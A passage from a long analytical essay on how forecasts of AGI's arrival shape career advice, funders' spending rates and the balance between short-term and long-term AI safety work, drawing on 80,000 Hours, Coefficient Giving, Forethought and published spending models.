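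A staff member replied that the main decision was how to use 80,000 Hours' existing staff and website, and that the website didn't reflect the urgency they felt. They wanted to "honestly communicate" what they believed. They accepted that a narrower focus might lose part of the traditional audience, which could even reduce the organization's influence on AI. Accepting that risk is some evidence that the staff believed the forecast, though they could have been sincere and still biased.

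People who are still undecided most need a neutral adviser, and they are often the least able to judge a forecast. In another forum discussion, a young newcomer described moving from clinical medicine toward preventing pandemics after reading 80,000 Hours' list of the world's problems. The newcomer thought that someone arriving after the change would feel pushed into AI before they were ready. Someone replied that effective altruist institutions had long favored AI, and that young people could form their own opinions more easily if the institutions admitted it. The newcomer partly agreed, but still wished 80,000 Hours had given some warning so that other groups could prepare to fill the gap.

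People can allow for an open preference more easily than a hidden one, provided they can get a second opinion. 80,000 Hours named other organizations that could give one, including Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. Its own advisers still discuss other subjects, but its 2026 job advertisement, *Open position*, described their conversations as "largely" about AI safety.

Another commenter asked 80,000 Hours to commit publicly to reversing course if AI missed stated milestones. The organization might promise, for example, to return to a broader focus if investment in AI fell below a certain sum, or if models still failed a chosen test by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it would have "a reasonably high threshold" for changing its approach. It planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, but did not name any in the announcement.

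In its review six months later, 80,000 Hours thought the change had gone well internally, because staff seemed more energetic and teams had revised their priorities. Both results would look the same whether AGI was 3 years away or 30. Published milestones would hold the organization to its forecast and give recruits who plan to go back if AGI doesn't come soon a way to decide when they have waited long enough.

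### Courses, fellowships and volunteering

The argument that people can go back to their previous work is more convincing when recruiters ask for less than a whole career. In the May 2026 interview, Todd outlined a plan for moving into AI safety within months. A person first learns the basics from a reading list and perhaps a BlueDot Impact course, then asks people at organizations they might join how to be in the best position for a job in three months. They then apply widely and use any spare time for a project to show employers.

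Someone can do much of this without leaving a job. A course that takes a few weekends may be worth taking even if AGI is unlikely, because little is lost if it turns out to be useless. Fellowships take longer. Todd mentions programs that last three months, a year or two years, and a two-year program can be as hard to fit around an existing career as a new job. To be fair to applicants, training programs that require more time should therefore explain more about timelines.

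Campaign groups can recruit volunteers without claiming much urgency. If an evening spent writing to legislators does one unit of good when AGI is near and wastes volunteer time worth 0.05 units when it isn't, the evening is worthwhile as long as the probability that AGI is near exceeds about 5%. Vael Gates nevertheless gave the shortage of time as one reason when asking for volunteers and money. Holly Elmore's approach of demanding a halt without debating dates has little disadvantage when a campaign asks for only an evening. It would be harder to defend if the campaign asked volunteers to resign from their jobs, because they would then need to know how soon the danger was likely to come.

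Urgency also affects how recruiters use their own resources. In 2021, 80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service, which finds candidates for employers, because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It restarted the service in 2023, partly because it knew more candidates and there were more jobs to fill. 80,000 Hours also says that transformative AI had come to seem more likely to arrive soon, which made programs with quick results more attractive. One would expect this from people who believe their own forecast.

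### How many people switched, and why

No published figures show how many people changed careers because of a near date. The closest are about how many sought advice:

| Year | Applications for advice from 80,000 Hours | Advising calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 |

Applications rose about tenfold in four years, but all of that growth came before the March 2025 announcement. The organization was also advertising, spending $4.8 million on social media ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years. It later concluded that the ads weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted.

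The first long video on 80,000 Hours' new YouTube channel was about *AI 2027* and had 5.1 million views by the time of the September 2025 review. But according to the organization's *Half-year update* (2026), a video that October about the "MechaHitler" incident involving the chatbot Grok also passed three million. That video was about something that had already happened, so a good story about AI can evidently attract a large audience without predicting that something will happen soon. View counts also don't show how many people changed careers.

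A speaker biography from the Hoover Institution credits the organization with helping more than 3,000 people into careers that tackle pressing problems. The organization knew of 142 people who had found opportunities through its job board in 2024, and a later survey of 91 employers and other organizations found about 181 new placements. The job-board figures include fellowships and volunteer projects as well as jobs, and don't separate people who changed fields from those already in AI safety. De Santis (2026) reports in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that headhunting had helped place more than 40 people since 2025.

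These figures probably miss many placements, because people and employers don't always report them. Even a complete count would not show why people took the jobs. 80,000 Hours could ask everyone it places when they expect AGI, and whether they would have taken the same job if they had expected it 20 years later. People are often wrong about their own motives, but their answers would at least separate those who moved because they expected AGI soon from those who wanted an interesting job in a growing field.

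More applicants do not necessarily mean more good hires. In the survey, about 21% of top candidates at the 45 organizations that gave usable answers came from the job board, but the number of weaker candidates had also grown since 2024. De Santis reports that about half of the people hired for roles the headhunters worked on had never been in the headhunters' database of more than 16,000 candidates.

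## How expected dates set the rate of spending

Funders face much the same choice with their money as recruits do with their working years. They can give now, or invest and give later, and they can't take a grant back if AGI turns out to be far away. A funder's *spending rate* is the share of its capital it gives away in a year. A funder that expects AGI soon has good reason to spend at a higher rate than one that expects it in decades. This would be true even if the funder kept its forecast secret and gained nothing from it, so fast spending is not in itself evidence of exaggeration.

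### When waiting pays

Suppose a funder's investments earn a return of *r* a year, and AI, if it has not arrived yet, has a probability *h* of arriving this year. Assume a dollar does the same amount of good in any year before AI arrives and no good afterwards. A dollar kept for a year grows to 1 + *r* dollars, but has only a 1 − *h* chance of still being useful. Waiting is expected to do more good than spending now only if (1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) is greater than 1.

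If *h* is the same every year, it follows from the median. For a median *m* years away, (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *m* times must equal one half:

| Median date of AI | Yearly chance *h* | Return needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year away | 50% | 100% |
| 4 years | 15.9% | 18.9% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 7.2% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| 40 years | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The last column shows the annual return at which money doubles by the median date. A donor can therefore use a shortcut and wait only if the money will double before that date. At 7% a year, money doubles in a little over ten years, so a funder with a twenty-year median may do better to invest. Doubling in four years takes 19% a year, which few investors can count on, so a funder with a four-year median should give now.

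Taken literally, this rule means a funder should give away either everything today or nothing this year. Giving everything today would be a mistake, because the best projects would soon have all the money they could use and the rest would go to worse ones. Suppose instead that doubling a year's budget halves the good done by the last dollar. The best plan is then to give away a fraction *h* of the remaining capital every year, which is 16% with a four-year median and 3.4% with a twenty-year one. The return on investments doesn't affect this fraction, because a higher return makes waiting more worthwhile but also makes the funder richer, so it can afford to give more now, and the two effects cancel.

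If extra money loses its value more slowly, the funder moves back toward either spending everything at once or spending nothing. Suppose that doubling the budget makes the last dollar only 30% less useful, and that investments earn 7%. The best spending rate is then 24% a year with a four-year median timeline and close to zero with a twenty-year one.

The median alone does not determine the rate either. In the earlier example based on Todd's argument about growth, AGI had a 12% chance of arriving in each of the next five years and a 3% chance in each later year, which puts the median a little under seven years away. If the last dollar again does half as much good when the budget doubles, the funder should now spend about 4.6% of its capital a year. With the same median but a constant yearly chance, it should spend 9.7%. The rate is lower in the first case because AGI is more likely to arrive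 very late, and the funder needs money for all the years until then.

Organizations also need time to grow. Suppose a research group with a budget of $10 million can expand by half each year without losing focus. If a funder supports this growth from the start, the group can use about $51 million in its fifth year. If the funder waits two years, the group can use only $22.5 million that year, however much money is available. Early grants therefore make later grants more useful, which favors starting soon but not giving everything at once.

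By this arithmetic, a funder whose median forecast for advanced AI moves from twenty years away to four should multiply its yearly giving by almost five. Its grantees would receive most of that money, so they have a motive to argue to the funder for near dates, even if the public never hears those arguments.

### The published models

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder that controls all the money for AI risk, estimated at $4 billion. Each year the funder divides its spending between safety research and influence over the companies that build AI. Influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. As preparedness increases, the chance that AGI goes well rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again at the end.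 A computer searches for the spending plan with the best chance of success.

The best average rates for 2022–2030 depend on the median date and on how hard it is to make AGI safe:

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should be spending at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best plan raised the chance of success by about 39% in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median. These gains are proportional, so a 39% gain would turn a 20% chance into about 28%. The essay gives different figures for the hard cases in different places, so this paragraph uses ranges.

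The S-shaped curve explains why the hard row falls so steeply. When AGI is near and the problem is hard, the funder has to spend heavily to make any progress along the curve. With more time, it can save until it has enough to reach the steep part. A richer funder can reach that part without saving first, so it should spend a larger share of its money. In the model, having ten times the capital raises the chance of success from 32% to 67%.

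Rates of 25% or 35% would deplete a fund more slowly than they suggest, because Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital was growing by 20% a year and that growth would fall to 8.5% over ten years. A fund that grows by 20% can give away about a sixth of its money each year without shrinking. In most cases the best plan was only 5–15% better than spending what the fund earned. With slower growth, the recommended rate fell, though it stayed above what funders were then spending. The growth assumption soon looked optimistic. One of the two funders that Cook and Corlouer named was the FTX Foundation, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt the next month.

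Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives much lower rates. In its model, AGI kills everyone unless funders have paid for enough safety research by the time it arrives, and nobody knows how much is enough. Funders set their spending rate once a decade. With a median arrival date of about 2050, the best rate peaks at 3% a year. With a median 100 years away, funders should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even with a median only ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade, and 1–2% after that if AGI still hasn't arrived.

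The recommended rates differ mainly because of different assumptions about what money can do after AGI. Dickens assumed that if the world survives, funders can still do good with their remaining money, so spending it all on safety gives up that later good. An earlier draft gave leftover money no value, and the best plan was then to spend far more each decade, sometimes everything. Cook and Corlouer likewise count only the chance that AGI goes well. A funder that expects AGI to bring either extinction or wealth for everyone has little reason to save for afterwards and should lean toward Cook and Corlouer's rates. One that expects familiar problems, such as malaria and factory farms, to remain has more reason to save.

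Dickens's dates also follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of late dates and slows spending for the reason given above. The model moves in ten-year steps, so a funder whose median is 2029 can't learn much from it. Dickens called it a toy model and used it mainly to check that shorter timelines call for faster spending at all. In the comments, Dickens guessed that the best spending rate was more likely than not above the community's rate at the time.

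Both models assume that a single decision-maker controls all the money, and their inputs are largely guesses. Both imply that funders should spend faster if they expect advanced AI sooner, and that funders in the early 2020s were probably giving too slowly. The spending rates they recommend for a funder who expects it soon differ by a factor of five or more.

Two months after the first essay, Cook (2022) estimated in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* how much a wrong forecast reduces a funder's chance of success. The essay compared a short AGI timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). If a funder is certain of the medium timeline but the short one is right, switching to the correct plan raises its chance of success by a relative 35%, which the essay's summary rounds to 40%. If it is certain of the short timeline but the medium one is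 right, switching raises the chance by a relative 20%.

That order reverses when safety is hard to achieve. The worst mistake is then to be wrongly confident in the short timeline, because the funder spends its money before it can reach the steep part of the curve. If a funder changes its probability for the short timeline by less than ten percentage points, its best plan hardly changes. So an organization that shades its dates by a few months does a large funder little harm, but one that persuades the funder to move its median from 2039 to 2027 could do a lot.

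Cook added that funders were spending so little in 2022 that even the medium timeline justified more. A fundraiser who exaggerated how short timelines were would therefore still have pushed total spending in the right direction. Spending rose in 2025 and 2026, so that may no longer be true.

A model that doesn't involve fundraising also favors early spending. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modeled an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. When the computing power for safety comes from the customers' share, the company should use it early, so that the knowledge exists before the dangerous systems do. With Gan's baseline numbers, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller.

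### Coefficient Giving speeds up

The field's largest funder has sharply increased its giving. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals:

| Year | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by September |

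In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. $168 million is about 4% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed for the entire field, and $1 billion is 25%. The donors' fortunes have grown since 2022, so the true rate in 2026 is probably lower. The totals also include promised money, some of which will reach grantees much later. Epoch AI's $68 million, for example, covers three years.

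The head of this grantmaking gives two main reasons for the hurry. The first is that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, "potentially within the next few years", and the grantmaker's own timelines have shortened too. The post cites as evidence progress in the models, AI systems that write software on their own, AI companies' rapid revenue growth and daily experience of using AI. It gives no median or probability, and says most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

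The second reason is that new donors may soon arrive. Coefficient Giving wants organizations to be large and stable enough by then to use the new donors' money well. It argues that funding received today is worth more than funding received in two years, because hiring and planning take time.

The prospect of new donors would give even a funder that ignored AI timelines a reason to hurry. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Jeff Kaufman, who usually gives away half of his income, considered giving from his savings as well. He reasoned that many Anthropic employees shared his outlook and might soon have billions to give, so his own money would do much more good if he gave it first.

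The break-even rule shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose the field's budget doubles next year and each dollar then does half as much good. Waiting beats spending now only if (1 + *r*)(1 − *h*) × 0.5 is greater than 1. A funder with a four-year median would need a return of 138%, and one with a twenty-year median would still need 107%, so the two should behave almost identically.

It is therefore hard to tell how much of Coefficient Giving's increase comes from its forecast. Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly expanding its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, and Stan reports that $1 billion of its 2026 giving goes to health charities recommended by GiveWell. Short AI timelines are not an obvious reason to give more to these causes, so the expected donors probably explain part of the growth in all areas. But Coefficient Giving describes the health money as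 a one-off surge, whereas it aims to keep increasing its AI grants as long as it finds good ones.

For years, a shortage of staff and projects may have mattered more than either reason. A reader of Dickens's essay thought Coefficient Giving based how much it saved on whether it could find good projects, and paid little attention to timelines. Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants there, later wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held back its spending. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few that were both excellent and ready for funding.

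*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. If they give away $1 billion a year, each has to place an average of $17 million to $33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone. It also discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer, so the article's call for more grantmakers comes from people close to the organization that is hiring them.

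### Checking grants in a hurry

Coefficient Giving has responded by shortening its investigations and dropping some steps, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. The money is for an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's grants have also become larger, and most of those over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

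Short timelines are a weak reason to skip checks that delay grants. With a four-year median, the chance that AI arrives during any three months is about 4%, so a check that delays a grant by three months is worth making if it improves the results by about 4.5%. With a twenty-year median, an improvement of about 1% is enough. Both figures are low, so if delay were the only drawback, even a funder in a great hurry should make any check that was reasonably likely to catch a bad grant.

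The stronger argument for lighter checks is that they save grantmakers' time. Suppose a grantmaker can thoroughly investigate 20 projects a year, and all 20 grants turn out well. With lighter checks they can make 40 grants, of which 32 turn out well and 8 achieve nothing. If money is plentiful, the lighter checks do more good. But some failures do damage, for example by discrediting a policy with legislators or speeding up dangerous research. In this example, thorough checks are better if each of the 8 failed grants does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a good grant does good.

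Which grants a funder hurries therefore matters more than its average speed. Renewing support for a well-known team is better suited to a quick decision than funding a new and politically sensitive campaign. Coefficient Giving says it has cut steps especially for grants that are clearly good enough, and that it still turns down many proposals, including good ones. Tsimerman's record in mathematics is easy to verify in 12 days, but it is harder to judge whether he can draw other mathematicians into AI safety, and a longer investigation might not have answered that.

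Funders can make up for some of the haste by tracking what their grants achieve. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Lewars writes that most donors in effective altruism estimate a grant's benefits beforehand but never check whether the estimates were right. One grantee's report called a project a success because it had made 20 policy recommendations, which doesn't show whether anyone followed them. Lewars suggests that the funder and grantee agree in writing on a few measures before the money goes out, that the grantee give a probability of reaching each one, and that they score the results once a year.

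Scoring grants takes little time, so short timelines are a poor excuse for skipping it. With a four-year median, there is an 84% chance that AI will not have arrived a year later, when the funder has the first scores and must decide whom to support next. The scores would also show whether the quick grants were doing worse than the slow ones.

### Money that depends on AI shares

A funder that spends quickly will have much less money in the years that matter if AGI arrives later than the funder expected. Suppose it earns 7% a year on what it keeps. After ten years, it will have about 35% of its original capital if it spends 16% a year, and less than 3% if it spends 35% a year. A funder whose median estimate for AGI is four years away should still expect an 18% chance that AGI won't have arrived after ten.

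The funder may run short even sooner if its wealth is in AI companies. One person who replied to Chen's question about an 80% crash within two years had got an estimate of 10% from the AI model Claude, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were heavily exposed to AI, in addition to the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a stake in OpenAI. One donor's fortune disappeared quickly when FTX collapsed, but a crash in AI shares could hit most of the field's donors at once.

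A 10% chance of losing 80% of an investment's value within two years lowers its expected return by about 4 percentage points a year. That matters more than the 3.4% yearly chance of AI arriving for a funder whose median estimate is twenty years away, but it adds little to the reasons a funder with a four-year median already has to spend quickly.

The projections of new giving are just as sensitive to share prices. Stan traces the widely quoted $40 billion a year to an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion. Ransohoff noted that annual giving could approach $100 billion if the companies' values doubled and donors gave a larger share. If the values fell by 80%, the same 10% would be about $7 billion.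 Anthropic's current value is also uncertain. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, called it a $1 trillion company a little over a week after its $1.5 trillion offering, though that may be a round number.

A crash would probably follow disappointing progress in AI, which would also make AGI look further away. Donors would then need to make their money last longer just when they had less of it. Even if money for AI safety did less good after a crash, as one of Chen's commenters suggested, the organizations would still have staff to pay. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity, and Redwood Research has a new funding recommendation of more than $70 million over two years. Both will need to renew their funding before 2030, and a crash could force them to lay off people they had just trained. Chen pointed out that a crash could also have a different cause, such as a government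 shutting down Anthropic in favor of a rival, and then AGI might be no further away.

Fear of a crash is mainly a reason to sell AI shares, and a donor who sells can still take time to decide where to give the money. Some donors may prefer to keep their shares because the shares would gain most if AI advanced quickly, and a funder with short timelines expects to need money most in that case. This works only if the donors can sell and give before AGI arrives. Most Anthropic employees still can't do either on a large scale, so for now the field's expected new money depends on Anthropic's share price.

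## What short timelines cost long-term work

Short AGI timelines make some AI safety organizations look more useful and others less. If AGI arrives in 2028, a group that tests today's models may have mattered a lot, while a program that teaches sixteen-year-olds about AI safety will have achieved very little. Student groups and training programs therefore stand to gain from longer timelines, which complicates the charge that short timelines serve the whole field. These programs also have the most to lose if funders act on a forecast that turns out to be too early.

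### Work that needs years

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, gives examples of work whose value depends on AI timelines. Outreach to high school and college students is worth much less if AI companies fully automate their research by 2027 than if they do so by 2035. Politicians need time to move from state or junior national offices to more powerful ones. Building up AI safety research in China would be slow, but MacAskill and Taylor think it would matter more later because China is more likely to lead in AI by then.

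The table applies the constant yearly chance of AI from the spending examples to work of this kind. The waiting times are invented.

| Activity | Years until it pays off | Chance that AI has not arrived by then (4-year median) | Same chance (20-year median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed safety plans that use existing techniques | 1 | 84% | 97% |
| Doctorate | 5 | 42% | 84% |
| Outreach to high school students | 8 | 25% | 76% |
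| Support for a state politician who later reaches Congress | 12 | 13% | 66% |
| AI safety institutions in China | 15 | 7% | 59% |

If AI arrived within two years, only the first activity would produce results in time. If the median forecast is 20 years, each of the five has a better than even chance of doing so, and a donor can choose among them mostly by how much good each would do.

The table understates the value of doctorates, because students do research before they graduate and may have no equally good alternative. Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that the usual alternatives are much worse at training people to lead research, though a doctorate is not the best preparation for most roles in the field. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* advises people to think more about how well a particular doctorate suits them than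 about the median estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Basic research may also keep some of its value. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI agents could continue research that people had only begun. One comment on it notes that this implies somewhat different priorities from research that people expect to finish themselves. For example, a researcher might spend more time stating the problem clearly and less time solving the first easy case. The plan also requires people to trust the agents with safety research, and how to do that may itself be an unsolved problem.

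The philosopher Toby Ord says he hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now considers it one of the best things he has done. After it came out, he thought there was no time for another book, but he has since changed his mind. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

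Work that prepares for an early arrival can also lose value. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will come two presidential terms after the current one, perhaps from companies that are not leading today. Someone who had spent 2026 getting to know the current administration's AI advisers would then have much less to show for it.

### What people can and cannot postpone

One forum commenter suggested doing the short-timeline work now and the long-timeline work later, if there is still time. This works for a report that would take three months to write in any year, but not for work in which each stage depends on the one before.

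Suppose a training program starts with ten mentors, and each mentor trains one new mentor every three years. The program will have 80 mentors in 2035 if it starts in 2026, but only 40 if it starts in 2029. Starting with 20 mentors in 2029 would make up for the delay, but a funder may not find the extra ten, because they are people the program would have trained in the meantime. Giving What We Can, a group that Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, took 17 years to reach more than 10,000 members.

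Shutting down long-term work can also do more harm than pausing it. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a guide from early 2025, warns student organizers that finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group. It gives this as one reason to keep groups running even if AGI seems close. Another is that AGI may take longer than expected.

Wrongly assuming that timelines are long is just as hard to correct. Someone who spends 2026 and 2027 on a doctorate, and then learns that AI has automated AI research, can't go back and do something quicker. Another commenter used this to argue for acting as if timelines were short, because people who learn that AI is further away than they thought still have time to change course. A researcher can switch projects, but a field that has stopped training people can't change course as easily.

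### Three dates for automated research

MacAskill and Taylor ask which timeline would give a person's work the most *leverage*, meaning how much good the work would do if that timeline turned out to be true. They leave out how likely each timeline is, so a donor or researcher has to factor that in.

Their three scenarios differ in when AI can do all the research needed to improve AI:

- By the end of 2027, the world still looks much like today's. One of the current leading US companies probably gets there first, and progress then speeds up quickly because better software is enough to drive it. The AI safety field has plenty of money but little time to spend it.
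- By the end of 2035, governments and businesses have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as today's. The United States is still likelier than China to lead, though other companies may have overtaken the current ones, perhaps after a slump in AI.
- By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The safety field has had nearly 20 more years to learn and grow, but it may have little influence over whoever builds the systems.

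The note then separates two ways to improve the long-term future. The first is to make an AI takeover less likely. Its benefit is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, since preventing one matters less if a dictator then seizes control of the world. The second is to improve the future if no takeover happens, for instance by making coups harder. Its benefit is the improvement multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover.

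To compare futures without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated four probabilities for each date and multiplied them:

| Probability of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controlling almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
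| Enough people in power with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No later failure to reflect or cooperate | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published result | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The result is an estimate of how close the future comes to the best possible one, on a scale from 0 to 1. MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor in every scenario, but only the ratios matter for comparing dates. The estimate for 2035 is 29% higher than for 2027 by Taylor's figures and 54% higher by MacAskill's. The note rounds this range to 30–50%.

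These percentages look more precise than they are. Taylor calls her numbers for three of the four probabilities "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure about the last one. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the third and fourth probabilities, which concern people's values and how well they reflect and cooperate. MacAskill and Taylor write that with a slightly different model, or on another day, they could easily have put 2027 first. There is also a small arithmetic error. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so her advantage for 2035 over 2045 should be about 75% instead of the published 93%, though the order of her three dates stays the same.

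The note is useful for the structure of its calculation. Research that would reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good.

MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, few other people will have had time to help. Money is harder to use quickly, because new organizations need staff and new staff need training. It also becomes easier to use if human-level AI arrives gradually and stays under control for a while, because a funder could then pay for thousands of AIs to do research. They therefore advise funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035.

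Both groups still need a forecast. Suppose that the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 scenario. A researcher can reduce the risk twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, and for a funder it is the other way around. In arbitrary units:

| | Benefit if 2027 | Benefit if 2035 | Should plan for 2027 if it is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 | 0.7 times as likely as 2035 |
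| Funder | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 | 2.8 times as likely as 2035 |

A funder who thinks the 2027 and 2035 scenarios equally likely should follow MacAskill and Taylor's advice and plan for 2035, but one who gives 2027 a 60% chance and 2035 a 20% chance should plan for 2027. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, in which automated AI researchers were likely to arrive in 2027, might be enough to make a funder switch to planning for 2027. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), which 80,000 Hours recorded in July, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away. A funder who agreed with him would have no reason to switch.

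In the note, MacAskill and Taylor favor focusing on timelines of ten or more years for work on improving a future without a takeover. Society is more likely to avoid a takeover if it has longer to prepare, which gives such work a better chance of mattering. They were unsure whether the work would be easier or harder by then. Their conclusion suits Forethought's own research, but readers can replace the guesses with their own.

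Longer timelines also give the field time to grow. According to the note, effective altruism has grown by 10–25% a year. Eight more years would roughly double its resources at 10% growth and multiply them by six at 25%. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the forum version of the note, warns about such projections in a footnote, which points out that $16.5 billion of the money once committed to the movement came from FTX.

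### The case for aiming early

The best-known argument for concentrating on early AI comes from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). It starts from the idea that the first efforts on a problem usually help most. If nobody knows how hard the problem is, each doubling of effort might add about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of one person's work then helps in proportion to 1/*x*, where *x* is the total work done before the deadline. That year does ten times as much good if the total is 100 person-years as it does if the total is 1,000. People will do less work in total if AI comes early, so each person's contribution counts for more.

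Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") with AI that arrives in the 50 years after that ("later"). He multiplied three ratios, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

| Soon compared with later | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely it is | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| How relevant today's work will be | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
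| How much more each unit of work counts, because there is less of it | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| All three multiplied | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |

With the median estimates, work aimed at early AI is about three times as valuable as work aimed at later AI, even though early AI is less than a quarter as likely. The ratio is about one-eighth if the lowest estimates are all correct, and more than 150 if the highest are.

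His second model counts only the effect of today's work on the field's growth. If an extra 1% of work now makes the field 1% larger in every later year, its benefit is the same whenever AI arrives, so having less time to work on early AI no longer matters. The value of an extra year of work depends instead on how much work each problem has already received, because a year is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The median estimate was that later AI had received three times as much work as early AI, so an extra year would do three times as much good on early AI if both were equally likely. But early AI was only 0.22 times as likely, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for later AI is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth was somewhere between the two models and tentatively concluded that the field should pay more attention to early AI.

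People sometimes cite this paper in support of very short timelines, but its "soon" period ran until 2035. That period includes both the 2027 and the 2035 scenarios in the Forethought note, so a funder can't use the result to choose between them.

The argument about neglect still applies, though. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full time to reduce risks from advanced AI rose from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. If they had done about 3,000 years of work by the end of 2025, when there were 1,000 of them, and their number now grows by 20% a year, they will have done about 5,600 years of work by the end of 2027 and 34,000 by the end of 2035. By the 1/*x* rule, an extra year of work in 2026 would then do about six times as much good if the deadline is 2027 as it would if the deadline is 2035. That is far more than the 1.3 to 1.5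 times that MacAskill and Taylor's estimates require, but it applies only to people who can do useful work immediately, and a first-year student can't add a year of skilled research before the end of 2027.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, gives further reasons to focus on short timelines. He argues that it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little, and that people think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems. He also expects more danger if AI arrives soon, and thinks most work does more good in dangerous situations. He has put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five.

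In the S-shaped model used in the spending studies, a little extra preparation helps most when success is already within reach, which isn't always when the danger is greatest. Someone who thinks a 2027 arrival would almost certainly end in disaster may therefore do more good by preparing for 2035. But someone who expects things to go well unless AI arrives very suddenly should worry most about the early dates.

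Greenblatt also argues that work aimed at short timelines remains fairly useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at long timelines does less good if AI comes soon. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, noting that urgent projects also build a research community that can move on to later problems. A person who learns to test models in 2026 will probably still be good at it in 2035. But hiring more testers in California won't produce a Chinese research institute or a senator who has followed AI for ten years.

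### Has the field cut long-term work?

There is little evidence that funders have cut long-term work because of AI timelines. Several programs have closed or paused, but the known reasons are mostly different.

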